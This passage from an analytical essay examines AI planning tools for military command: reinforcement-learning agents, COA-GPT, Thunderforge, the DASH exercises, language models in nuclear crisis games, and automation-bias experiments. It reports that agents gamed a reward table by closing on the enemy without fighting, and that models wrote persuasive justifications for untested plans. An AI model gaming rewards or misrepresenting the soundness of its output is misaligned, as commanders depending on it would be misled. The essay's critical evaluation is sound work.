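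The reward table may also be part of the problem. Killing ten enemy soldiers and thereby destroying their squad would earn 9.5 points, but 5,000 decisions that each reduced the distance to the enemy would earn 10. Even alternating steps forwards and backwards would earn 0.0012 points per pair, and the table has no penalty for taking time. When there were no kills or losses, moving closer was the only listed source of points, so the agents presumably earned their high scores by approaching the enemy without fighting.

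The training method also reduced the value of a future reward by 1% for each decision that came before it. At the start, a victory 500 decisions away was therefore worth only about 0.03 points, while moving steadily closer was worth about 0.2. A better search might help if the agents were stuck on a local optimum, but if the table rewarded the wrong behavior, it would only find more efficient ways to produce that behavior.

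Corbett proposes starting the agent's training with the leader's own plan as an example. One technique would train the agent to imitate the plan so closely that a second program could not tell the two apart. Corbett prefers another, advantage-weighted actor-critic, which favours the leader's actions where they earn good rewards but lets the agent improve on them. He has not yet tested either. Leaders would still draft a plan, and so would understand the problem well enough to judge the software's version. But an agent that starts from the leader's idea may be less likely to find an attack the leader overlooked, and it would still learn from the same rewards.

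Even a successful six-hour search would come far too late for an air-defence crew, which would need an agent that had finished training. Probasco and colleagues warn that AI systems are prone to fail when conditions differ meaningfully from those in training. An enemy's first use of a new missile would create such conditions.

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes a South Korean design that would cover the whole planning process. A language model would extract tasks from the orders of a higher headquarters, and other software would map the enemy from images, speech and text. The system would then generate several plans and test each in a war game against the enemy's most likely plan. It would recommend one based on its chance of success, expected losses and reliability. The paper contains no experimental results.

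Park and colleagues believe that current AI could generate all possible courses of action if it had the necessary data. This is hard to accept because, in the Swedish example, placing sixteen platoons alone gives two billion billion possibilities. Testing plans only against the most likely enemy plan is also risky. Suppose the enemy has a 60% chance of attacking from the north and a 40% chance of attacking from the south. Plan A works 80% of the time against the northern attack but only 10% of the time against the southern one, while plan B works 65% of the time against either. Plan A would score higher in a war game that tested only the northern attack, although its overall chance of success is 52% and plan B's is 65%.

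A plan's score in simulation may not predict how well it will perform in battle. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few tactical or operational models have been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics. The score may also measure the wrong things. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, notes that American commanders in Vietnam measured progress by enemy dead. Units exaggerated the count, and it could not measure the Viet Cong's determination to keep fighting. He cites a later study in which only 2% of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure.

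Gallitelli also cites a study of 752 battles that found force ratios and casualty estimates useful. Enemy losses are a fair measure when the order is to destroy a squad, as in Corbett's test, but a poor one when the purpose is to protect a town.

### Plans written by language models

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting a likely continuation, using patterns learned from enormous amounts of writing. A commander can therefore give it the aim in ordinary English, without a formula or a table of rewards. An early public example is COA-GPT, which Goecks and Waytowich (2024) built at the US Army Research Laboratory using versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed.

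COA-GPT received a mission to cross a river, destroy the enemy and seize an objective. It also received the locations of four bridges, the coordinates of every friendly and enemy unit, and short extracts from military doctrine. Within seconds it produced plans, each with a name, a summary and an order for every friendly unit. The user could pick a plan, ask for changes in plain language and approve the result. The software then ran the plan in a version of the computer game StarCraft II that researchers had modified to resemble a tank battle.

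The best version of COA-GPT scored 3.4% below an expert human player and above earlier programs trained with reinforcement learning. One of those programs needed 112,000 simulated battles to learn this single scenario, whereas COA-GPT could accept a new map or set of units without retraining. But COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the expert or the earlier programs did.

Goecks and Waytowich suggest this may be because COA-GPT gave each unit one order at the start, while the expert steered the units throughout the battle. The 3.4% figure therefore compares a plan fixed in advance with a person's play during the game. The scoring may also have hidden the losses. A unit earned 10 points for crossing a bridge and lost 10 if it was destroyed, so a unit that crossed and was then destroyed had no net effect on the score.

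The test also made planning easier than it is in war. The enemy's units held fixed positions or flew a fixed patrol, and the software received the location of each one. The human feedback followed a script. In the first round, for example, the instruction was always to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The experiment shows that COA-GPT could act on a good correction, but it did not test whether a hurried commander would think of one.

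Language models can also give bad plans convincing explanations. COA-GPT's instructions required the model to explain why each plan was feasible and acceptable. The model wrote this explanation together with the plan, before any simulation, so its persuasiveness was no evidence that the plan would work. Small errors are also easy to miss. In the sample plan in COA-GPT's instructions, an order listed under an aviation unit mistakenly carries an infantry unit's identification number. There is no sign that this affected the results, but an officer with one minute to read sixteen orders could overlook the same mistake in a real plan. Ordinary software could catch many such errors by checking that every order refers to the right unit and that the unit has enough fuel to carry it out.

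Getting a model to follow a whole staff's corrections is harder. In *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*, Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) list several problems that researchers had yet to solve, including combining different kinds of feedback in one system, inferring people's intentions over a long plan and dealing with conflicting advice. They also want software to pass on critical information that only a few people have. If five officers prefer the northern road and a sixth knows that it is mined, the software should not simply follow the majority.

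Thunderforge, a Pentagon project, applies language models to planning on a much larger scale. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, chose Scale AI to lead a prototype. Microsoft and the defence firm Anduril are partners. According to Defense One (2025), the system is to combine language models with simulations and interactive war games. The contract announcement that MeriTalk quotes describes AI agents that simulate these games and refine proposed courses of action.

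Thunderforge's first users were to be the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. DefenseScoop (2025) lists its initial tasks as planning campaigns, allocating resources across a theatre of war and making strategic assessments. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* reports that the Indo-Pacific command planned to use Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy.

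This work is slower than missile defence. Combining language models with simulation seems sensible, because a war game can expose flaws that are hard to see in a well-written summary. But if similar language models write the plan and play the enemy, they may overlook the same enemy move. None of these accounts reports how often Thunderforge's plans proved sound.

Language models are also used in live operations. Park and colleagues cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic's model Claude helps analyse intelligence and prioritise potential targets within the Maven Smart System, a US military intelligence platform. In testimony published by the House Armed Services Committee, Stanley (2026) said that the Pentagon's approach to AI had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in US Central Command's region from weeks to hours. This claim does not establish whether the choice of targets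 improved.

### What should reach the operator's screen

Corbett notes that the Army's command systems lack an effective way to display uncertainty. Showing a range of possible outcomes would help, but the operator also needs to know whether the uncertainty affects the choice. In the interceptor example, suppose the true chance of a hit could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8. The expected loss of the 2–1 split would fall from 4.5 to 1.2 across that range, but 2–1 would remain the best split. A crew with little time mainly needs to know that the advice holds across the range, and what would change it. The advice would change if the depot's value fell below 0.9, or if the second missile had less than a 22.5% chance of being real.

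Some uncertainty will remain however good the sensors are. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a fair coin. Many tosses can establish that heads comes up half the time, but they do not help predict the next toss. An enemy's next move is uncertain in the same way, so the screen should distinguish forecasts of it from forecasts based on physics, even if both are given as 80%.

Missing data is easy to overlook because the software may fill the gap with a guess. Park and colleagues would draw observed enemy units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines. The estimates would rest partly on doctrine, such as the assumption that the enemy puts artillery behind high ground. The distinction is a good idea, but it disappears once both kinds of unit enter a war game and the software reports a 73% chance of success. The software could rerun the game with the estimated units in other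 positions and report whether the ranking changes. The map should also distinguish ground that a drone has searched and found empty from ground that nobody has searched.

Schubert and colleagues warn that commanders who see only the best plan may end up ignoring the system. Showing the ten highest-scoring plans may not help, because they could differ only in the position of a single platoon. The program therefore groups similar plans and presents the best of each group. In the case with seven platoons, it found 51 groups, only two of which contained a plan that stopped the enemy. A commander can see at once from this how narrow the choice is. The group display also shows averages, such as 4.57 infantry platoons at one location. Because a commander cannot order a fraction of a platoon, the real plan, which puts five platoons there, should be just as easy to see.

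The software should also list options that it rejected because of a rule, and name the rule. If it rejected "one interceptor for each missile, one in reserve" because somebody had set a rule to use every interceptor, an officer with the authority to waive that rule needs to know. The list can include only options that the software can represent. If the designers never allowed for a reserve, the list will not include any plan with one, and users have to learn about that limit in training.

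COA-GPT simulated a plan only after the user had approved it. A system for real operations should simulate plans before approval, so that the commander can still choose another if the simulation predicts heavy losses.

It is unclear how much of this people can use under pressure. Schubert and colleagues leave the interaction between their system and the decision-maker for later research, and Corbett plans to study how AGAMOTTO affects leaders' workload. A staff with several hours could compare groups of plans and rerun the simulations. A missile-defence crew with 100 seconds could perhaps take in the recommended split, the next-best split, the assumption most likely to change the advice and a warning about old data. With ten seconds for each missile, even that is probably too much. The crew would have to review the site values and excluded options at the start of the shift, when there is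 still time to check details such as whether the depot has any fuel.

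## How machine plans compare with human plans

The main public comparison between plans written by software and by people comes from a series of US Air Force exercises in Las Vegas, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each exercise, programmers have a week or two to build tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. The software was much faster than people in all three exercises of 2025, and in the third the best tool also produced better plans. But the tasks and measures differed between exercises, so the results do not form a single trend.

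### Choosing an action, then a weapon

DASH 1, in April 2025, tested software for the early decision of what to do about something that has appeared on the battlefield. The official account is *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). The tools had to work out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable, from attacking the object to rescuing or resupplying it. Four companies and a team of military programmers built them, and American and Canadian battle managers tested them. The crews worked through one scenario without the new software, then similar scenarios with it. On average, they decided seven times faster with it. Compared with people working alone, the software also handled more than twice as many problems and gave three times as many valid answers, with a similar error rate.

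The crews did the unaided run first, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. The organisers could have checked this by having half the crews start with the software. Practice alone is unlikely to make crews seven times faster, but this design cannot show how much of the gain came from the software.

In July 2025, DASH 2 moved on to choosing which weapon or other asset to use against an identified target. Six companies and one military team took part. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, based partly on watching the exercise, explains why people find this slow. A single task may require a weapon on one aircraft, another weapon on a second, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link. The crews also had to consider Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers and satellites, and one battle manager said he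 lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems.

Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force later gave reporters the best-known figures. He said that staff produced three COAs in about 16 minutes, while software produced ten in roughly eight seconds (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). That is a 400-fold difference in plans per minute. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the team behind the exercises, gave DefenseScoop a much smaller figure of 16 times faster. Even ignoring the number of plans, going from 16 minutes to eight seconds is 120 times faster, so the two officers were probably not measuring the same thing. One may have timed the software alone and the other a crew using it, though this is not clear from Ohlund's wording.

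General Claude added that some of the software's plans were not viable, and that the errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that recommended a weapon with an infrared sensor for cloudy weather. The aircraft in such a plan may be in range and the weapon powerful enough, so an officer would have to know both the weapon and the forecast to see the fault. Claude blamed the errors on the two-week coding period, which left no time to build in checks.

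### What the 6,000 solutions were

The U.S. Department of War's release on DASH 2, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in one hour, or about 300 per problem. This figure and the general's ten COAs almost certainly do not both count complete plans. The task was to match weapons to targets, and DefenseScoop describes the output as a ranked list of available weapons and other assets for each tasking. The 6,000 solutions are best understood as entries in such lists. Each entry is one way of carrying out one task and may lack the supporting forces that a full plan needs.

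Many entries may also be near-duplicates. A tool that makes ten options in eight seconds could make 300 in four minutes by refreshing its list thirty times as the simulated battle changed. This is a guess, although Ohlund said the tools could rank their recommendations according to the evolving situation. Nobody has reported how many of the 6,000 differed in ways that would matter to a commander.

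According to the release, the machines also produced 30 times as many options as people did alone. Ohlund said that the software's error rate was about the same as people's. If both statements are right, the software also produced about 30 times as many bad options. He added that about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid and that a single correction to its algorithm would have raised this above 90%. This suggests that programmers can improve such tools quickly, but a tool that offered 300 options would still produce 30 wrong ones at 90% validity, down from 90 at 70%.

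### The 97% result

DASH 3, held in September 2025, required whole COAs, including supporting forces such as refuelling aircraft and units to suppress enemy air defences. Seven teams again built tools, and British battle managers joined the Americans and Canadians. The US Air Force reported that evaluators considered 97% of the best tool's plans viable, compared with 48% of the plans people made. People typically took about 19 minutes, while the software took less than a minute. This is the strongest public evidence that software can produce better plans than people, as well as produce them faster.

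The comparison is between the best of several tools and people in general. Even if all seven tools were equally good, luck would make one of them look better than the rest. If each tool's true rate was 90% and evaluators judged 30 plans from each (the real number is not public), there would be a 76% chance that at least one tool scored 97% or better. Luck could therefore account for several percentage points, but not for the gap between 97% and 48%.

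The unfamiliar problems probably explain more of it. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* draws on a later interview in which Ohlund described the caveats. Most participants knew air operations best, but the problems included an odd electromagnetic signal and a disabled Navy ship adrift as well as airstrikes. One participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants had an hour, under deliberate pressure, to work from about 20 pages of briefing documents, and they often forgot or misremembered the many figures in them. More than half of the human plans failed, so the test probably took these trained people well outside their normal work.

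An experienced joint staff facing familiar problems might therefore do much better than 48%. But in war, tired people also face unfamiliar problems, and a tool that stores every missile's range would be useful then.

Before timing began, the company behind the 97% tool had also put the briefing data into a uniform format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. An air-defence unit could prepare data on its own interceptors in advance, but not an intelligence report that arrives during an attack. The data were unclassified approximations, which let the companies take part without months of security checks. Using approximations put the battle managers at a further disadvantage, because they were used to real performance figures on real networks.

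The general's example of a bad DASH 2 plan involved cloud, but the DASH 3 simulation could not fully include weather. Staff added some weather effects by hand, such as a closed airfield or a delay. A tool might have scored 97% without anyone testing whether it would still send an infrared weapon into cloud.

Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations, the false or irrelevant output that language models are prone to produce. Breaking Defense notes that using a clearly defined set of data checked by people is a well-known way to reduce them. In a battle, the reports reaching the software would often conflict, and the enemy would have planted some of them.

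Writing a COA is also only one of the 13 steps the Air Force counts in developing an executable plan. If software got each step right 97% of the time and nobody corrected its mistakes, only about 67% of plans would be free of errors. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an initially sceptical participant, described some of their output as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a good foundation. This suggests that some plans counted as viable still needed work, but it is hard to tell how much without the evaluators' criteria.

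### Linking the tools together

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three tasks in a larger exercise, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH). According to Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, one tool recommended actions against a target, a second ranked the forces that could carry them out, and a third built COAs around the best matches. Each simulation used tools from different teams, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the tools.

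Linking tools lets the Air Force replace a weak one without rebuilding the rest, but it also passes errors from one tool to the next. If three tools are each right 97% of the time, all three would be right about 91% of the time. If each is right 90% of the time, that falls to about 73%. The battle manager at the end of the chain might see a sensible COA for an action that the first tool should never have recommended.

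Captain Adam Sochia, one of the battle managers, said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now complete five or six in the same time, or about one every ten minutes with people involved. His figure is one participant's estimate after a week's practice, but it may be a better guide to what a crew can expect than the eight seconds of DASH 2. He measured the benefit in extra taskings rather than extra thought about each one, which is how critics of the technology expect headquarters to use the time it saves. Ohlund described a different aim, to give the responsible commander better options sooner.

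The reported results of MASH are less detailed than those of the earlier exercises. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that analysis was still under way but that early trends resembled previous successes. He gave no viability figure. The next DASH event took place in July 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force, which reported on it in September. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a crew led by a Space Force officer and a scenario in which the rules of engagement changed as the crew worked. Software measured each trial so that crews and programmers could immediately see the effect of the tools, but the article includes none of those measurements.

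The Air Force does not appear to have published full data for any of these exercises. The public record is mostly summaries by officials, who called the results of the first three exercises initial. It does not include how many plans the evaluators judged, what standard they applied, whether they knew which plans came from software, or how the weaker tools did. Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force psychologist involved in the research, told the Dayton Daily News (*Air Force advances AI tools*) that the tools were "not perfect" but that people and machines together would outperform either alone. The published DASH 3 figures cannot test this claim, because they compare software's plans with people's plans and do not show how many bad plans remained after people had chosen among the software's suggestions and corrected them.

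### How long it takes to read the plans

If a tool produces ten plans and each has an independent 97% chance of being viable, the chance that all ten are viable is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, which leaves a 26% chance that at least one is not. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of plans and for the DASH 2 tool's 70% viability rate, and assumes that each plan takes 30 seconds to read.

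| Plans offered | Reading time | Chance of at least one bad plan at 97% viability | Same at 70% viability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 seconds | 3% | 30% |
| 3 | 90 seconds | 9% | 66% |
| 10 | 5 minutes | 26% | 97% |
| 300 | 2.5 hours | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

Reading all 6,000 solutions from one company's hour in DASH 2 would take 50 hours. Even the ten COAs that took eight seconds to generate need five minutes of reading, so the full process takes just over five minutes against 16 for the staff's three plans. The software's lead shrinks from 120 times to about three. If a proper check took more than about 95 seconds per plan, ten machine plans would take longer to generate and check than the staff needed to write three. (Somebody should check the staff's plans too, but the people who wrote them already know most of what is in them.)

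A radar crew with 100 seconds before it must launch could read three plans and would have ten seconds left to decide.

If plans fail independently, the chance that the first two of ten are both bad is below 0.1%, so a commander who only wants a workable plan gains almost nothing from reading the other eight. More plans help mainly when they differ in substance, which is why similar ones are grouped on the screen.

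An officer who reads only the top few plans relies on the software's ranking, which offers little protection against errors the software cannot detect. A tool that does not account for cloud will rank the infrared weapon as highly on a cloudy day as on a clear one. Once programmers know about the problem, they can add an automatic check, which would be much quicker than asking an officer to look for it 300 times but would not catch other omissions that nobody has thought of yet.

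Errors of this kind also undermine the assumption that plans fail independently. In the extreme case, either all ten plans are viable or all share the same fault. The chance that the list contains a bad plan then drops from 26% to 3%, but if one plan is bad, there is no good plan to switch to. Comparing the plans would not reveal the fault, because they would all agree. An officer would have to notice something missing from every plan, and controlled experiments can test whether people are able to do this under pressure.

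### Language models in simulated crises

Ohlund said that future DASH exercises would present ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Crises between nuclear powers are an extreme case of such problems. Evaluators can establish whether an aircraft has enough fuel, but they cannot be as sure whether a threat will make an enemy back down. Researchers who test language models in such crises have therefore mostly measured escalation, meaning how forceful the models' choices are.

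*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies from 2024. In the first, Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of invented nations. Most models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases an arms race ended in nuclear use. In the second, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted the models' answers. These findings are now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old.

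Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had newer models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a score, with 1,000 for all-out war, but showed the models only verbal descriptions.

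The table shows how often each model reached four levels of escalation.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games, but signalling means alerts, posturing and demonstrations, without using a weapon. Weapons are first used at the second level, tactical use. The percentages also rest on few cases. Each model appeared 14 times, 12 times against rivals and twice in one game where it played both sides. Gemini's 7% is one deliberate choice of all-out war. GPT-5.2's 14% is two cases, both caused by random accidents that Payne had built in, which sometimes replaced an action with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 had made severe nuclear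 choices in both cases, but the accidents turned them into all-out war.

The result most relevant to urgent decisions is that GPT-5.2 escalated further in games with a deadline. In the nine games without a stated deadline, it crossed the tactical threshold in only one of its six appearances. In the 12 games with one, it crossed the threshold every time. Its median peak on the escalation scale rose from 175 to 900, and its win rate rose from zero to 75%. Each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate its effect from that of the scenario's other features. He still attributes the change to the deadlines because the models behaved consistently across scenarios. The deadlines limited the number of turns, not thinking time, so the games do not show how a model performs when it has only seconds to answer. They do suggest that telling a model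 that time is running out, which a staff using one could hardly avoid in a real emergency, can change its advice.

Deadlines also made the models' forecasts worse. In one game, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it carried out. Gemini wrote that this "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strategic strike, but then forecast something milder and lost to a nuclear attack. The same weakness would matter in planning software that tests a course of action only against the enemy's most likely move, because a danger may appear in the analysis without affecting the recommendation.

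No model ever made a concession, even when it was losing badly, although the ladder included eight, from a minimal one to complete surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. Payne suggests that training may have made it easier for models to escalate than to give way, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game's design may also have contributed, because every game had a winner, and a player trying to win has little reason to make a concession that might save millions of lives but lose the match. Reward tables in planning software have a similar problem.

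### Asking for advice instead of a move

Payne's models acted as leaders, whereas Jensen and colleagues tested something closer to the advice a decision support system gives a leader. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied which country the model was advising and how the situation was described. Eight models each answered the resulting 9,514 versions five times, for about 380,000 responses. The American models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Llama 4 Maverick, and the Chinese ones were DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3. Several of their developers have since released newer models. Some of the researchers work for Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it leads the Thunderforge planning prototype.

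In the escalation scenarios, the models chose among taking no forceful action, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its responses, and Claude never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of responses depending on the model.

This looks very different from Payne's results, in which most games included tactical nuclear use. Part of the difference is that a game offers many chances to escalate. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2% chance on each turn would produce nuclear use in about 28% of games, still far below the 64% to 86% that Payne found. Most of the models were different versions, but GPT-5.2 was in both tests, so newer models cannot be the whole explanation. An opponent that keeps escalating, a record of earlier moves and the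 need to win probably explain much of the rest. A model that gives restrained answers to single questions might therefore give quite different advice many days into a crisis.

The advice was also inconsistent. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% (42% for DeepSeek), the runs included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in two runs out of five, an officer who asks once has about a 40% chance of receiving that advice and cannot tell that another attempt would probably have produced something milder. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time and used a setting that leaves some randomness in the answers. Reducing the randomness should make the advice more repeatable, but not wiser. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also recommended nuclear use most often.

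The country being advised affected the models' answers more than the wording of the prompt did. Averaged across models, nuclear threats or use made up 31% of answers for North Korea and about 10% for the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points, and the rise was statistically significant for only three models. Some differences between countries may be reasonable. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, while China has a policy against using nuclear weapons first, which some models cited when advising it. Language may also matter, as Jensen and colleagues cite work by Touchent in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. Allied headquarters that differ in country or language could therefore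 receive different advice from the same model on the same question.

The fixed list of answers left out some options a diplomat would want to try. In a rerun of a sample of questions with "none of the above" added, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses. Across all topics, the alternatives they gave mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. The study had no human comparison group, so it does not show whether experts would have been more restrained or more consistent.

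### Why a viable plan may still be unwise

A commander might ask for a way to stop missile launches from a coastal base, and the software might propose bombing the radar that guides the missiles. If the aircraft had enough fuel, the weapon suited the target and the weather was clear, DASH evaluators would probably mark the plan as viable. But if the radar also warns the enemy of nuclear attack, destroying it could look like the start of one, so the plan could be a disaster even if it worked as intended. A more cautious plan, such as a limited strike meant to signal restraint, could fail because the aircraft could not reach the target.

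Specialists can check a plan's viability against data on fuel, range and weapons, and will usually agree. Whether the plan is politically prudent depends on how an enemy will interpret it and on what the commander's own government is willing to risk. Informed people disagree about both, which is one reason Jensen and colleagues did not mark any answer as correct. Political effects also take longer to judge. A crew finds out within minutes whether an interceptor hit, but a threat that seems to have worked today may persuade the enemy to build more missiles.

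An escalation score does not measure prudence. A model that always advised doing nothing would never escalate, but following its advice might mean abandoning an ally under attack, and a credible threat sometimes prevents a war. Averages can also hide a model's most serious recommendations. Gemini recommended no escalation in 58% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions, more than any other model, but was also the most likely to recommend using a nuclear weapon.

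How useful a viability score is depends on the decision. When missiles are already falling towards a city, shooting at them raises few political questions once the crew is sure what they are, so a 97% viability score would cover most of what a commander needs to know about the plan. The same score would leave out much more of what a commander needs to know about a plan to destroy the launchers on enemy territory before they fire.

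## What experiments show about people checking machine advice

The published DASH results do not show how often people catch the software's mistakes. Controlled experiments can measure this, but few use a military task, and fewer involve soldiers. Existing experiments suggest that people accept some bad advice and reject some good advice. When the software is very accurate, rejecting good advice can do more harm than accepting bad advice.

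### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, judging by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, which they were free to ignore, from what the researchers described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Chance determined whether the suggestion was right.

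Horowitz and Kahn combined scores for each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. After AI advice, people at the bottom of the index changed their answer about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% around the middle and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

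Changing an answer is not always a mistake, however. These percentages combine right and wrong suggestions, so the 16% could reflect sensible caution or a failure to use good advice. Some evidence supports sensible caution. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. But the estimate for those with the most AI background is based on few people, as only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly.

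Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They compared errors only in the easier rounds, where people could work out the answer from the picture. When the AI's advice was wrong in these rounds, the cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3% of the time and the other participants 18.2% of the time, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

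Kahn and colleagues call this the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The result is encouraging, but it cannot show that military training caused the difference between the cadets and the public. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after three more years of exposure to AI tools. The public sample also came from nine countries, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. The cadets were not experienced officers, and they were not tested in combat.

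The 8.3% also leaves out cases in which a cadet had already chosen the wrong answer before receiving it as advice, and so had nothing to change. The cadets therefore did not catch all of the other 91.7% of wrong suggestions. In practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers. If both groups did as well in the timed rounds, the cadets ended with the right answer after about 69% of wrong suggestions (77 minus 8) and the public after about 34%. These rough catch rates are probably too high, because the timed rounds were harder than practice.

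Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that people are more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. But the 45% probably includes rounds in which cadets already had the right answer and so had no reason to switch. About half of the suggestions were right, so the figure would otherwise mean that cadets rejected almost 90% of the good advice, although most of them probably agreed with it from the start.

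We can still roughly estimate the cadets' false override rate. If 23% started with the wrong answer and about 11% switched after good advice, then about 12% ended up wrong despite being told the right answer. The estimate depends heavily on exactly how many suggestions were right, and the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 20%.

### What people say about AI and what they do

The cadets and the public expressed almost the same overall trust in AI, scoring 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, and individual trust scores did not significantly predict who would follow it. The cadets were both more excited about AI than the public and more worried about its dangers. They tended to disagree that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public tended to agree.

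Paul Lushenko has surveyed American cadets and serving military personnel. Kahn and colleagues summarise his work, some of it with Robert Sparrow, as showing that some military respondents trust AI in theory but have conservative views about how to use and oversee it. One of his studies was a conjoint experiment, a type of survey in which people usually judge imaginary systems whose features vary at random. This is a good way to learn which safeguards officers want, but it cannot measure how often they catch a machine's errors, because an officer who asks for close oversight in a survey may still approve a bad target at the end of a long shift. The growing trust of some DASH participants in their tools doesn't measure this either.

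Some apparent faith in machines may be a general willingness to take advice. The cadets responded to suggestions from an algorithm much as they did to those from a human analyst. But they switched almost twice as often when told that the source had been extensively tested and trained as when told that testing was still under way. The matched public sample made no such distinction. If people defer to advisers in general, putting a junior analyst between the software and the commander may not be much of a check, especially if the analyst mostly passes on the software's output.

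### Retargeting missiles and planning strikes

In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain studied a decision closer to choosing a course of action than the simple judgement of identifying an aircraft from its outline. The US Navy was developing the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight, and a single strike might involve 128 missiles. When a new target appeared, an operator would have to choose which missile to divert.

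Sixty-four engineering students trained for about an hour and a half, then worked from a printed grid of missiles and targets. Each made one decision with the software's advice and one without. The advice was a circle beside each of three possible missiles, shaded from white for a poor fit to black for the best. For half of the students, the software's top choice was wrong because they had intelligence that its algorithm could not take into account. Such intelligence might be a report that another target was about to appear, which could be a reason to save the best missile.

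The students decided significantly faster with the advice, but they were no more accurate overall. Those with wrong advice made significantly more mistakes than those with right advice (p = 0.024, so chance would produce a difference at least this large only about one time in 40). They also took no longer to decide when the advice conflicted with the intelligence they had, which suggests that many did not stop to resolve the conflict. But each student made only one decision with advice, and the extra intelligence may itself have made the problem harder.

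Cummings and Guerlain responded by removing the ranking from the next version of the design. The software would still exclude missiles that could not do the job, such as those that lacked fuel or carried the wrong warhead, but the operator would choose among the rest without a recommendation. This seems sensible, because checking the fuel of 128 missiles is tedious and has a definite answer, while choosing the best missile may depend on facts the software does not have.

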